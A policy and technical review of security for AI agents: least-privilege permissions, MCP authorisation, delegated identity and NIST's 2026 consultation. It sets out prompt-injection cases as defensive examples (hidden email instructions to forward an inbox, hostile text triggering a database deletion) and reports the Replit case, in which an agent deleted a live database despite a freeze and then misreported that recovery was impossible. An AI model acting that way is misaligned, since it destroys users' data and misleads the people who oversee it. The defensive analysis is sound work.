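"Rogue agent" is also ambiguous. Unlike the OWASP list, the joint guidance uses it for a compromised agent that spreads harm to others. That would include the billing and refund agents once the attacker controls them. An organisation can avoid much of this confusion by recording who or what directed the action, which limit it broke and what it affected. It can then apply whichever label a regulator or customer uses.

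### Who has to act, and who can make them

It's unclear who should have reviewed the scheduling component. The joint guidance treats vetting third-party components mainly as a job for developers and vendors. But in the scenario, the organisation that deployed the agent also added the scheduler, so it took on part of a developer's job, perhaps without realising it.

After the attack, the agent's supplier could reasonably say that its product was safe until the customer connected an unvetted component, and the customer could reasonably reply that a well-designed agent wouldn't have relied on old authorisation decisions. For this agent, the agreement on responsibilities that Booth and colleagues recommend should name who approves new components and who ensures that permissions expire.

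A private company can legally ignore all five frameworks unless a contract requires otherwise. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that this freedom may not last, because voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and procurement rules and insurers to adopt it too.

They cite no cases to support this prediction, but it is plausible. Customers who lost money through the support agent could argue that published guidance had, since May 2026, described checking each request as good practice. They could also cite the advice on low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which almost no support agent with access to accounts would meet. Agencies that expect courts or insurers to use their guidance have good reason to define "low-risk" and "non-sensitive", even when compliance is voluntary.

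### What commenters told NIST in 2026

NIST's request for information closed on 9 March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 submissions from organisations and individuals, while Wallsten and Oh Lam put the number of substantive comments at over 80. In May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5). In it, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents face novel security threats, that these threats are a barrier to adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

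The commenters' agreement that agents face new threats is weaker evidence than their agreement that older principles still apply. NIST had asked for threats "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems" and said the request focused on the novel risks of having a model inside the system, so commenters would naturally describe new threats. But NIST also asked whether existing practices might be inappropriate for agents, which gave commenters an opening to reject them.

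The most common position in Wallsten and Oh Lam's review was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks with agent-specific overlays or profiles rather than build a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, were among those who took this position. NIST's planned agent overlay would largely meet this request, but the agency hasn't published it.

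Several commenters, including Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, also asked for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. In the support scenario, such a layer could have refused any account change that didn't match an open ticket, whether the scheduler used the agent's access directly or misled the model. Some filings cited adaptive attacks in support, probably those of Nasr and colleagues, so those filings may add little independent evidence.

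Trade associations were more concerned about rigid requirements. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that blanket or overly prescriptive rules could hinder useful agents without improving security much. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the technology trade group TechNet wanted standards that set outcomes and leave the design to companies, as it says aviation regulators have done. TechNet feared that early mandates would lock in security methods before the field had found the best ones.

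Requiring outcomes rather than particular designs is hard to reconcile with the calls for deterministic enforcement, which is a particular kind of design. An outcome standard for the support agent might require that it never change an account without a valid request from the customer. The company could choose how to meet that standard, but someone would have to test whether it had, and current evaluations of agents are unreliable. Until testing improves, a requirement for a specific safeguard may be easier to verify than an outcome, although it is more likely to become outdated.

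The required outcome also needs a reliability target. Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that today's agents fall short. If the support agent handled 10,000 requests a day, 99.9% reliability would allow about ten failures a day, and 99.999% would allow about one every ten days. Ten failures a day might be tolerable if they were misrouted tickets, but probably not if they were wrongful refunds.

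Commenters' commercial interests also matter. Okta, which sells identity services, wanted agents treated as "first-class digital identities", and Elastic proposed a security operations centre that monitors and isolates agents. Both may be right, but the number of companies recommending a measure is weak evidence of how well it works. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses could become a barrier to competitors. They don't think any one company can currently dictate the framework, because the filings came from firms in many parts of the market. They found only one commenter that raised the competition problem directly. This was ACT, an association of app developers, which warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

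The comments also predate the joint guidance, the summer's escapes from test environments and the October definition of a control incident. They are a good record of what the industry wanted in March, but commenters might now give higher priority to restraining agents that nobody has hijacked.

The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that significant gaps remained in guidance on tool access and on how multiple agents should interact securely. Four disputes remain for an operator of the support agent: how narrowly it can limit permissions and tools, whose authority the agent acts under when it opens a customer's account, whether dividing the work among more agents adds safety or risk, and how far it can rely on human approval and monitoring.

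## How narrowly permissions and tools can be limited

Least privilege is easiest to apply when somebody knows what a job requires before it starts. Suppose an employee tells the office assistant to do everything on a to-do list that Alice emailed. The operator can't tell which permissions the assistant needs until it opens the email. If the operator grants every permission such a list might require, an attacker could misuse that access through a hostile message. If the operator grants only permission to read Alice's email, the assistant can read the list but can't carry out the tasks.

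The dispute is mostly about how much of an agent's access an operator can decide in advance. A company can safely assume that a scheduling assistant will never need to delete a database, but it can't know whether a future request will involve a supplier's calendar.

Operators can also limit how an agent uses its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what inputs the agent may give it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. The additional levels make least privilege easier to apply. An operator who can't predict whether the office assistant will need to send email may still know that it should write only to people already in the thread.

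### Six ways to narrow access

| Method | When someone decides | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | At deployment | A list of what this kind of agent does | The agent holds everything the role might need, on every task |
| Per-task permissions | When the user makes a request | A clear and trustworthy description of the task | Some needs appear only once work has begun |
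| Expiring credentials | When a step needs access | A service that issues and withdraws credentials | An attack during the job still has working credentials |
| Policy decision point | At every tool call | A route that no call can bypass, and rules for each tool | Bad rules allow bad calls |
| Sandbox | At deployment | An isolated environment with the files and programs the agent needs | Real emails and payments have effects outside it |
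| Network allow list | At deployment | A known list of destinations | A permitted destination can still receive stolen data |

An operator can combine these methods. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire with the job, and they also recommend that extra rights for a sub-task end as soon as the sub-task does. Expiry would have helped with the customer-support agent. It would do less for an office assistant hijacked halfway through a ten-minute job, which could still send many emails before its credentials expired. A limit on recipients would cover that case.

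Sandboxes and network allow lists suit some agents much better than others. A coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of the code, connecting only to the sites that supply its software packages. A research agent may need to read pages that nobody could list beforehand. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent tools, cites research agents that can connect to any outside domain as an example of excessive permissions, because they can send data anywhere. The operator of such an agent might follow Meta's Rule of Two and keep private files out of the sandbox instead of restricting its connections.

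### A harmless call through a policy check

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that sets permissions for each task and then checks every tool call. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid particular tools, with conditions on what the agent may enter into them. The researchers' worked example is a request much like the one about Alice's to-do list:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy. It allows only a search for Alice's email, by sender and subject.
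2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading recent email, looking up the account and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts to that account only. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
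4. The agent reads the emails, writes the summary and calls the posting tool, with the user's account as the recipient.
5. Progent finds the rules for the posting tool and tests any "forbid" rules first. None applies. It then compares the recipient with the condition in the "allow" rule, finds that they match, and lets the call run unchanged.

If no rule had matched, Progent would have refused the call and returned the reason to the agent, so that the agent could try another way. In the paper's example, one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule allowing the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox, and the user still receives the summary.

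Hostile text could also mislead the model that writes the policies, so Progent uses ordinary software to check each update. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

An update to an agent's policy counts as narrowing if it allows nothing that the old policy refused. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. A mathematical solver determines which kind an update is, covering every possible input without trying them one by one. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink. This doesn't guarantee that the first policy was narrow enough or that the approvals were wise.

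### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion the model proposed, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee can't explain the results. Even a policy written from the user's request and never updated cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection seems to have come from a language model predicting reasonably well what the task needed.

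That is encouraging for per-task permissions, but many AgentDojo requests have a clear goal. Vague requests made attacks easier in the AutoDojo tests, and they also give a policy writer less information for deciding which permissions a task needs.

A simpler defence, which asked a model which tools the task needed and removed all the others, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks. Removing a tool can make the task impossible, while leaving it in place lets an attacker use it for anything. The comparison is good evidence for limiting recipients, amounts and files as well as tools.

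When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a travel agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

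### Permissions for a role or for a task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how much more protection task-level permissions offer than fixed roles. The data set has 600 requests, each labelled with the permissions it needs, from a fictional company with six departments. The 15 possible permissions are weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk. An agent that holds all of them scores 31, and Noyan measures how much of that total each method removes.

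Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of their unnecessary access. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions needed for each task raised this to 84.4%.

However, the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%. The 84.4% figure includes these mistakes as reductions in risk, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

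Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a configuration fit for deployment must withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tested as an alternative, withheld necessary permissions from only 10% of tasks at its most generous setting, but its precision dropped to about 0.70.

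The predictions also depend on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too much access if an attacker alters it. A role limit still holds in that case, so it is worth keeping one underneath the task-level permissions.

A method from November 2026 finds out what a task needs by experiment. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, remove tools from an agent in a sandbox and see whether it can still finish. They define a tool's necessity for a task as

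*P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)*

A tool that an agent uses often may still score close to zero if another tool could do the same job. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a small set of tools. When it can't tell which of two roles fits a new request, it grants only the tools common to both and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

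Across 325 benchmark tasks and 160 tools, PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%. Luo and colleagues also measured the blast radius, which is the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach by starting from the most useful tool the agent is allowed. PRISM reduced it from 100% with full access to 15.9%. Under these limits, the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Agents also fail some tasks when they have every tool, so the restrictions don't explain all the failures.

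PRISM needs a sandbox that it can reset after each attempt and a representative sample of tasks. An office could probably supply both for routine scheduling. But the sample may omit a task that staff do once a year, such as closing the accounts, and PRISM would then treat any tool used only for that task as unnecessary.

### Fewer tools, and simpler ones

Luo and colleagues describe an operations assistant connected to five servers, which together give it 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. Current software usually makes every tool available for the whole session, even if the user only wants to find out why a software release failed.

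An operator can apply least functionality without predicting what any single task will need. For example, the operator can remove a cloud storage connection that nobody has used for months. *MCP-38* warns that permissions otherwise build up, because developers request more access for new features and don't give it up when they retire old ones.

The approved tool lists in the joint guidance also cover versions, which matters because an update can add functions that nobody has reviewed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some tools load new packages while running, so the list should ideally cover what a tool can load.

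Read-only tools are another simple measure. An assistant that only answers questions about meetings could have a tool that reads the calendar and none that edits it. Tests suggest that it is unwise to connect both kinds of tool and rely on the model to choose the read-only one.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents six tools for each of 544 simulated tasks. Any of the six could do the task, but three had more privileges than necessary. Their Over-Privileged Tool Use Rate measures how often an agent used one of those three within five turns while it still had a lower-privilege tool to try.

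Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Newer models may do better.

Agents chose over-privileged tools more often when Yang and colleagues made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that seems careful in a demonstration may therefore be less careful when the network is unreliable.

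Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool selection. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Showing agents each tool's privilege level may also help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that this reduced premature use of the stronger tools, especially alongside an instruction to follow least privilege. If a weaker tool is enough, removing the stronger one is more reliable than any of these methods.

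### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the request, and the server carries it out, often using its own credential for a database or mailbox. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

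The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow its rules if they support authorisation at all. Those that run as local programs should take their credentials from settings on the machine. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving an application limited access to an account. Four of them matter most here:

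- A server must accept only access tokens issued for that server.
- It must not pass on any other tokens.
- The agent's software should request only the "scopes" it needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading files.
- If a later action needs more, the server should refuse it and name the missing scopes, and the software can then request a new token.

The first two rules are requirements, but the two on narrow permissions are recommendations. The last recommendation also tends to expand permissions, because the software adds the new scopes to those it requested before. This process has no equivalent to Progent's third step, in which the agent lost the ability to post to anyone but the user.

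The July revision now requires an agent's software to check which service issued an authorisation response whenever the response names one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This makes it harder for one service to pose as another, but it doesn't affect how much access the agent asks for.

Optional rules also allow servers to run without authorisation. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth credentials. Some may offer only public information, such as weather forecasts, and have little to protect.

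The specification can't establish whether a tool is trustworthy. A tool's description and its results both reach the model as text, so either can carry a prompt injection. Because agents favour persuasively described tools, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language. *Exposed by Design* describes another risk, the "rug pull", in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved the tool.

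Pinning a tool to one version prevents a rug pull if the operator runs the server itself. On a remote server, the supplier controls the version. The operator could keep a copy of the approved descriptions and disconnect the server if they change, but this wouldn't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stayed the same.

### How much excess access MCP servers request

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases, and sorted database operations into three classes: reading data, changing data and administering the database. It recorded "documented over-provisioning" when a server's setup instructions specified a higher class of access than its code appeared to use.

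It appeared in 207 of the servers, or 81.5%. The instructions for 47 servers called for full control of the database, although 31 of those servers contained only commands to read data and add records. One server's instructions recommended full control even though its code only read three tables. The code of 46 servers contained working passwords or other credentials.

The comparison leaves out commands that a server receives only while running, so the figure may overstate the excess for servers that run whatever command the model writes. The figure also describes setup instructions, which a careful operator can ignore, but many operators probably follow them because they are the quickest way to get a tool working.

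Excess access is also common in ordinary IT. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Organisations tolerate this partly because people and programs leave most of their spare access unused. Organisations have less reason to tolerate excess access for an agent that tries a more powerful tool after two errors.

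MCP's rules largely don't cover these database permissions. They cover the connection between the agent and the server but not the server's credential for the database, so an MCP server could follow the whole specification and still hold an administrator's password.

The best remedy is a separate database account with narrow permissions for each server. Where servers share an account, Ma and colleagues propose a check on the computer that runs them. The operator gives each server a ceiling, and the check allows an operation only if

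*class of the operation ≤ ceiling of the server*

with reading lowest and administration highest. The researchers gave a reporting server an administrator's credential and used hostile text to make it delete a table of names and email addresses. With a read-only ceiling in place, the check stopped the deletion before it reached the database.

Across 123 working servers, the check preserved legitimate operations. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median queries per second by 13.6%, a modest slowdown for protection that doesn't depend on the model. But three classes are very coarse, so a server limited to read-only access could still read every customer's record.

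### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

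OWASP lists the case under rogue agents, and the agent did ignore its instructions. According to SaaStr, it had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But a more basic fault in SaaStr's account is that the agent had direct access to live data while Lemkin was still developing the application. He had assumed that the development and preview versions used separate databases, but they shared one.

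The agent needed a database to build and test the application, but it didn't need permission to delete the live one. Anyone could have seen this without predicting the agent's steps. A fixed boundary between test data and live data would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced such a boundary within days, along with better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the production database, which holds the live data. For most applications, the agent can view that data through a read-only copy.

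The agent can still affect live data in some ways. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the application can also remove that column from the live one. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the customer test them on a copy and waits for approval. The separation between development and live databases applies only to databases that Replit manages. The safety of an outside database depends on what the stored credential allows.

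Under Replit's previous system, copying an application also copied its database connection, so two applications could change the same data. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost a year after the deletion.

### Evidence that task-level permissions work at scale

None of these tests followed employees using task-level permissions in their ordinary work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria for judging such systems. It proposes measuring attacks prevented, wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of audit records.

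A convincing trial would run for several months in a few organisations. Some staff would use an agent with task-level permissions, and others would use the same agent with a well-designed role and fixed limits like Replit's. Fixed limits are the right comparison because they are easy to set up and already prevent some of the worst outcomes. The researchers would count completed tasks, wrongful refusals, requests for approval and permissions that the agent never used. Skilled testers would attack both groups, as in the test proposed earlier for model-level safeguards.

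Small error rates would matter in such a trial. If a company gave its agents 5,000 tasks a day, Noyan's 21% would leave about 1,050 tasks without a permission they needed. If each task were a separate session, PRISM's 6.8% would mean about 340 requests for confirmation. Staff interrupted that often are likely to ask for broader permissions or approve whatever appears on the screen. The organisations should therefore agree on an acceptable rate beforehand, as Noyan did.

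The trial should also include many vague requests, like the one about Alice's to-do list, and continue through changes of tools and models. Permissions that fit in the first month may be too narrow or too broad by the sixth, and somebody has to update them. The results should report the hours this takes, because a small company may be unable to spare them.

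## Whose authority an agent acts under

An operator must decide whose permissions an agent uses before narrowing them. Suppose Priya, a sales manager, asks the office assistant to move a meeting and send the supplier a price list. The calendar and the mail system must each identify the requester. The assistant can log in as Priya, use a service account (an account for software, often shared by several programs), or identify itself as a separate principal acting for Priya.

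The choice affects what an investigator can find out later. The last column below shows what the mail system might record if the assistant sent the supplier a confidential file by mistake.

| Arrangement | Case for it | Failure it invites | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's login | Nobody has to set anything up | The assistant can do everything she can | "Priya sent the file" |
| Shared service account | It works overnight and after she leaves the company | It has enough access for everyone it serves | "Service account sent the file" |
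| Separate identity, acting for Priya | The operator can limit, record and disable the assistant separately | Someone must manage many more identities, and some services may ignore them | "Assistant sent the file for Priya" |

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. The practice is appealing because an agent on a user's laptop can immediately open her files and run her programs, and it can't use her login to reach a system that she can't.

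The assistant can reach everything Priya can, including salary records she needs once a year. If she later denies placing an order, the company can't show whether she or the assistant placed it, which is the repudiation threat in STRIDE. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox or similar restricted environment. That would protect many of her files, but the log would still show only her name.

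A service account suits work with no user present, such as a nightly stock check. Problems often start when a team reuses an existing account for an agent. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent whose developers do this to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has exceeded its purchasing authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these clearly shows what happened.

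Bradshaw's case is invented, but the weakness of shared credentials is well known. Many programs log in with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. If a thief used a copy of an agent's key, the log could record the thief's actions under the agent's name. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Microsoft reports that it is already seeing abuse of shared secrets such as API keys in agent deployments.

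### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making each agent a "distinct principal" with a cryptographically anchored identity. In practice, the agent signs a message with its own private key, and the service it contacts checks the signature against the matching public key. Someone who knows only the agent's name can't pass this check.

The agencies also recommend a trusted registry that links each agent to its authorised roles. The operator periodically compares the registry with the agents actually running, which should expose any agent that a team built for a trial and forgot. Services refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. The agencies' advice to use short-lived credentials also applies to these identities.

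With this arrangement, the company can disable the assistant without locking Priya out, but it has more identities to manage. If 2,000 employees each had three agents, the company would have 6,000 extra identities to create, check and remove. Someone also needs to be responsible for the nightly stock check, which no user requested. Bradshaw recommends giving every agent a named sponsor, which would cover this case.

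### Delegation, step by step

A separate identity shows which agent is calling, but the calendar also needs evidence that the agent may act for Priya. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange is a standard way to provide it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. A token in this case is a short digital record, signed by the authorisation server that issues it. For the office assistant, an exchange could work as follows:

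1. Priya logs in and allows the assistant to work for her. The assistant's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The assistant uses its own key to get a second token, which identifies the assistant.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that permits it to edit calendar entries.
4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that the company's rules let this assistant act for Priya. It may grant less access than the assistant requested.
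5. The server issues the new token, with Priya as the "subject" and the assistant as the "actor". The token also specifies the service it is for, the actions it permits and when it expires, perhaps in ten minutes.
6. The calendar checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions before it makes the change. It then records both names.

RFC 8693 also allows the assistant to leave out its own token at step 3. The new token may then identify only Priya, and the calendar's log entry would be the same as if the assistant had borrowed her password. An assessor should therefore check the tokens and the calendar's log rather than rely on a product's support for token exchange.

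Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. NIST cites protocols designed to prevent this, such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the agent must also prove that it holds a particular key.

### What both the user and the agent may do

Suppose the company has set these permissions:

| Action | Priya | Assistant | Assistant acting for Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move Priya's meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
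| Move the finance director's meetings | No | Yes | No |
| Read her team's salary records | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a supplier's invoice | Up to $5,000 | Up to $200 | Up to $200 |

The last column contains only what Priya and the assistant may both do. The token can narrow this further, so the full rule is

*permitted actions = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(token)*

With a token for editing Priya's calendar, the assistant could move her meetings but couldn't approve even a $50 invoice. The rule in the second row prevents a confused deputy. The assistant can edit the finance director's calendar because it also works for the director, but Priya can't use that access. The same rule would have stopped the insider who got the patching agent to delete firewall logs.

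Token exchange provides a place for both names, but the company must set the policy that enforces this rule. A service that checks only Priya's permissions gives the assistant her access to salary records, and one that checks only the assistant's permissions gives Priya its access to the director's calendar.

The rule is also awkward for an agent that serves a group. If Priya and four colleagues share the assistant in a chat channel, limiting it to what all five may do could make it nearly useless, but letting it do whatever any one of them may do could reveal the salary records to the other four. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), found no popular protocol that supports shared agents. The company may have to check each reply against the permissions of everyone who can read the channel.

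### What the standards cover so far

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, argues in a white paper that users should delegate authority to agents instead of letting agents impersonate them. An agent would then prove what the user has authorised while remaining distinguishable from the user. South finds that OAuth works well inside one organisation when the agent responds to a user directly. OAuth may fall short when an agent works across organisations, continues after the user has left or serves several people at once.

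Standards bodies are working on some of these gaps. The table follows NIST's August description of the field.

| Standard or project | What it could add for the assistant | State in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for running software | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for one specific action instead of a broad category | Available |
| AuthZEN | A common way to consult an outside policy decision point | Available |
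| WIMSE | Software identities that work across several systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for the employer's login service to vouch for Priya to another application | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request, with permissions that shrink as agents pass work on | In development |
| FIDO's work on agents | Agent credentials tied to a consumer's identity | Early |

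A published standard helps only if the services an agent uses have adopted it. In its March reply to NIST, a threat modelling group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that the identity systems organisations have implemented do not match what people and agents expect of them.

MCP's rules largely leave open how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it. South notes that this login often depends on custom code. If the server uses a shared account, the service's log will list changes under that account instead of Priya's name.

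Agents that operate a web browser create a different gap. The assistant could use a supplier's website in Priya's logged-in session without requesting a token. South warns that such agents bypass the controls that organisations place on direct connections between programs. Even a company with an excellent identity system for its agents could have one working under a user's login.

### NIST's identity project

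NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products. The February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposes a project to do this for agents. It lists five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate access, logging their actions, and tracking where their prompts and data came from.

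The suggested uses are everyday office work, security operations, and software development and deployment. Office work includes managing calendars, so the project could test something very like the assistant. The paper also includes questions about whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to bind it to a person's identity when that person approves an action. A company needs to settle these questions before it buys an identity system, because the answers determine how many identities it must manage and what its logs must contain.

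The August post gives more direct advice. Agents should have unique identifiers and credentials tied to the user or system that operates them, and their tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and usable only with the intended service. The series continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026).

The NCCoE demonstration is still to come. Galluzzo (2026) described the project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, and reported more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems and lessons from building them. Most companies would find that more useful than another list of principles, because it would show which products work together and where they fail.

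NIST wants to build on established identity standards. Some readers objected in comments on the August post. One argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies wanted systems to establish authority for each consequential action, and to do nothing if they can't. These are fair criticisms of relying on identity alone, but they don't justify discarding the standards, because checking each action still requires identifying the agent and whoever it is acting for.

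### A valid identity and the wrong intention

Suppose a hostile email gets the assistant to send Priya's price list to a competitor. The assistant has its real key and a valid token, and both it and Priya are allowed to email outsiders, so every identity check passes. The log correctly records that the assistant sent the file under Priya's authority, but this doesn't show that she wanted it sent.

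The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a response to the concept paper, proposes tying an agent's permissions to an intention declared by a person. If Priya had declared that the price list was for one supplier, a check outside the model could stop the agent from sending it to anyone else. As with other defences, a vague request would make this check less useful.

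South contrasts a button click, which grants permission for something specific, with the text, images and email threads that an agent has to interpret. If a model turns Priya's request into a formal declaration, hostile text may also influence the declaration unless the model sees only her words. Asking her to confirm each declaration would be safer but would give her more to approve.

Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intention behind its actions. A stated intention could help an investigator reconstruct an honest mistake, but it would be poor evidence if the agent had been hijacked. Their plan to track the sources of prompts and data looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account. CaMeL's labels already track the source of a recipient's address.

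### Delegation across organisations

Suppose the assistant asks the supplier's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent books a courier. The courier has no reason to accept a token from Priya's employer unless it trusts the employer's authorisation server. In a comment on the August post, Hushmesh, a company developing a different identity architecture, points out that the courier would also rely on the employer's staff, infrastructure and key handling. Each further organisation in the chain adds its own staff, infrastructure and key handling to what the courier must rely on.

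RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors as well as the current one, so the courier might see that the request began with the assistant. But under the standard, services must ignore those earlier actors when deciding on access. The list is useful for an investigation if each organisation preserves it. South also finds no clear way to ensure that permissions shrink as one agent delegates to another.

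Withdrawing access can take longer than the lifetime of any one token. Suppose Priya's employer withdraws the assistant's authority at 3:00, one minute after issuing a ten-minute token. If the supplier only checks that the token is still valid, it will accept the token until 3:09. At 3:08, the supplier could exchange that token for a ten-minute token of its own, which would last until 3:18. The courier could exchange the supplier's token at 3:17 and keep access until 3:27.

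A rule that no new token may outlast the one it came from would end access at 3:09, but only if every organisation followed it. Very short lifetimes cause problems for long jobs, which have to renew their tokens. Each renewal should check whether Priya or her employer has withdrawn permission. Withdrawing permission promptly still won't retrieve a price list that the courier has already downloaded.

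### What a working demonstration would have to show

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026) demonstrates an identity design with two users, two agents, a tool, a model and a third-party service. A demonstration needs roughly this many parts to test delegation. With only one user, nobody could tell whether the system kept each person's permissions separate.

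NIST's demonstration could begin by having two users ask the same agent for a file that only one of them may see. The service holding the file should refuse the unauthorised user's request, even if the model tries to fulfil it. Investigators who didn't build the system should then try to identify the user, agent and original request behind each action from the logs. They would need logs from both the authorisation server and the final service, because a shared account at the last step can hide the user.

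The team should also withdraw an agent's authority halfway through a job and measure how long the last service keeps accepting its requests. A test with hostile email would show which harmful actions still pass every identity check, and the team should report those alongside the attacks that failed.

The concept paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That is a sensible start, but success inside one company wouldn't show that delegation works between the assistant, the supplier and the courier. At least one later test should include an organisation with its own authorisation server and administrators.

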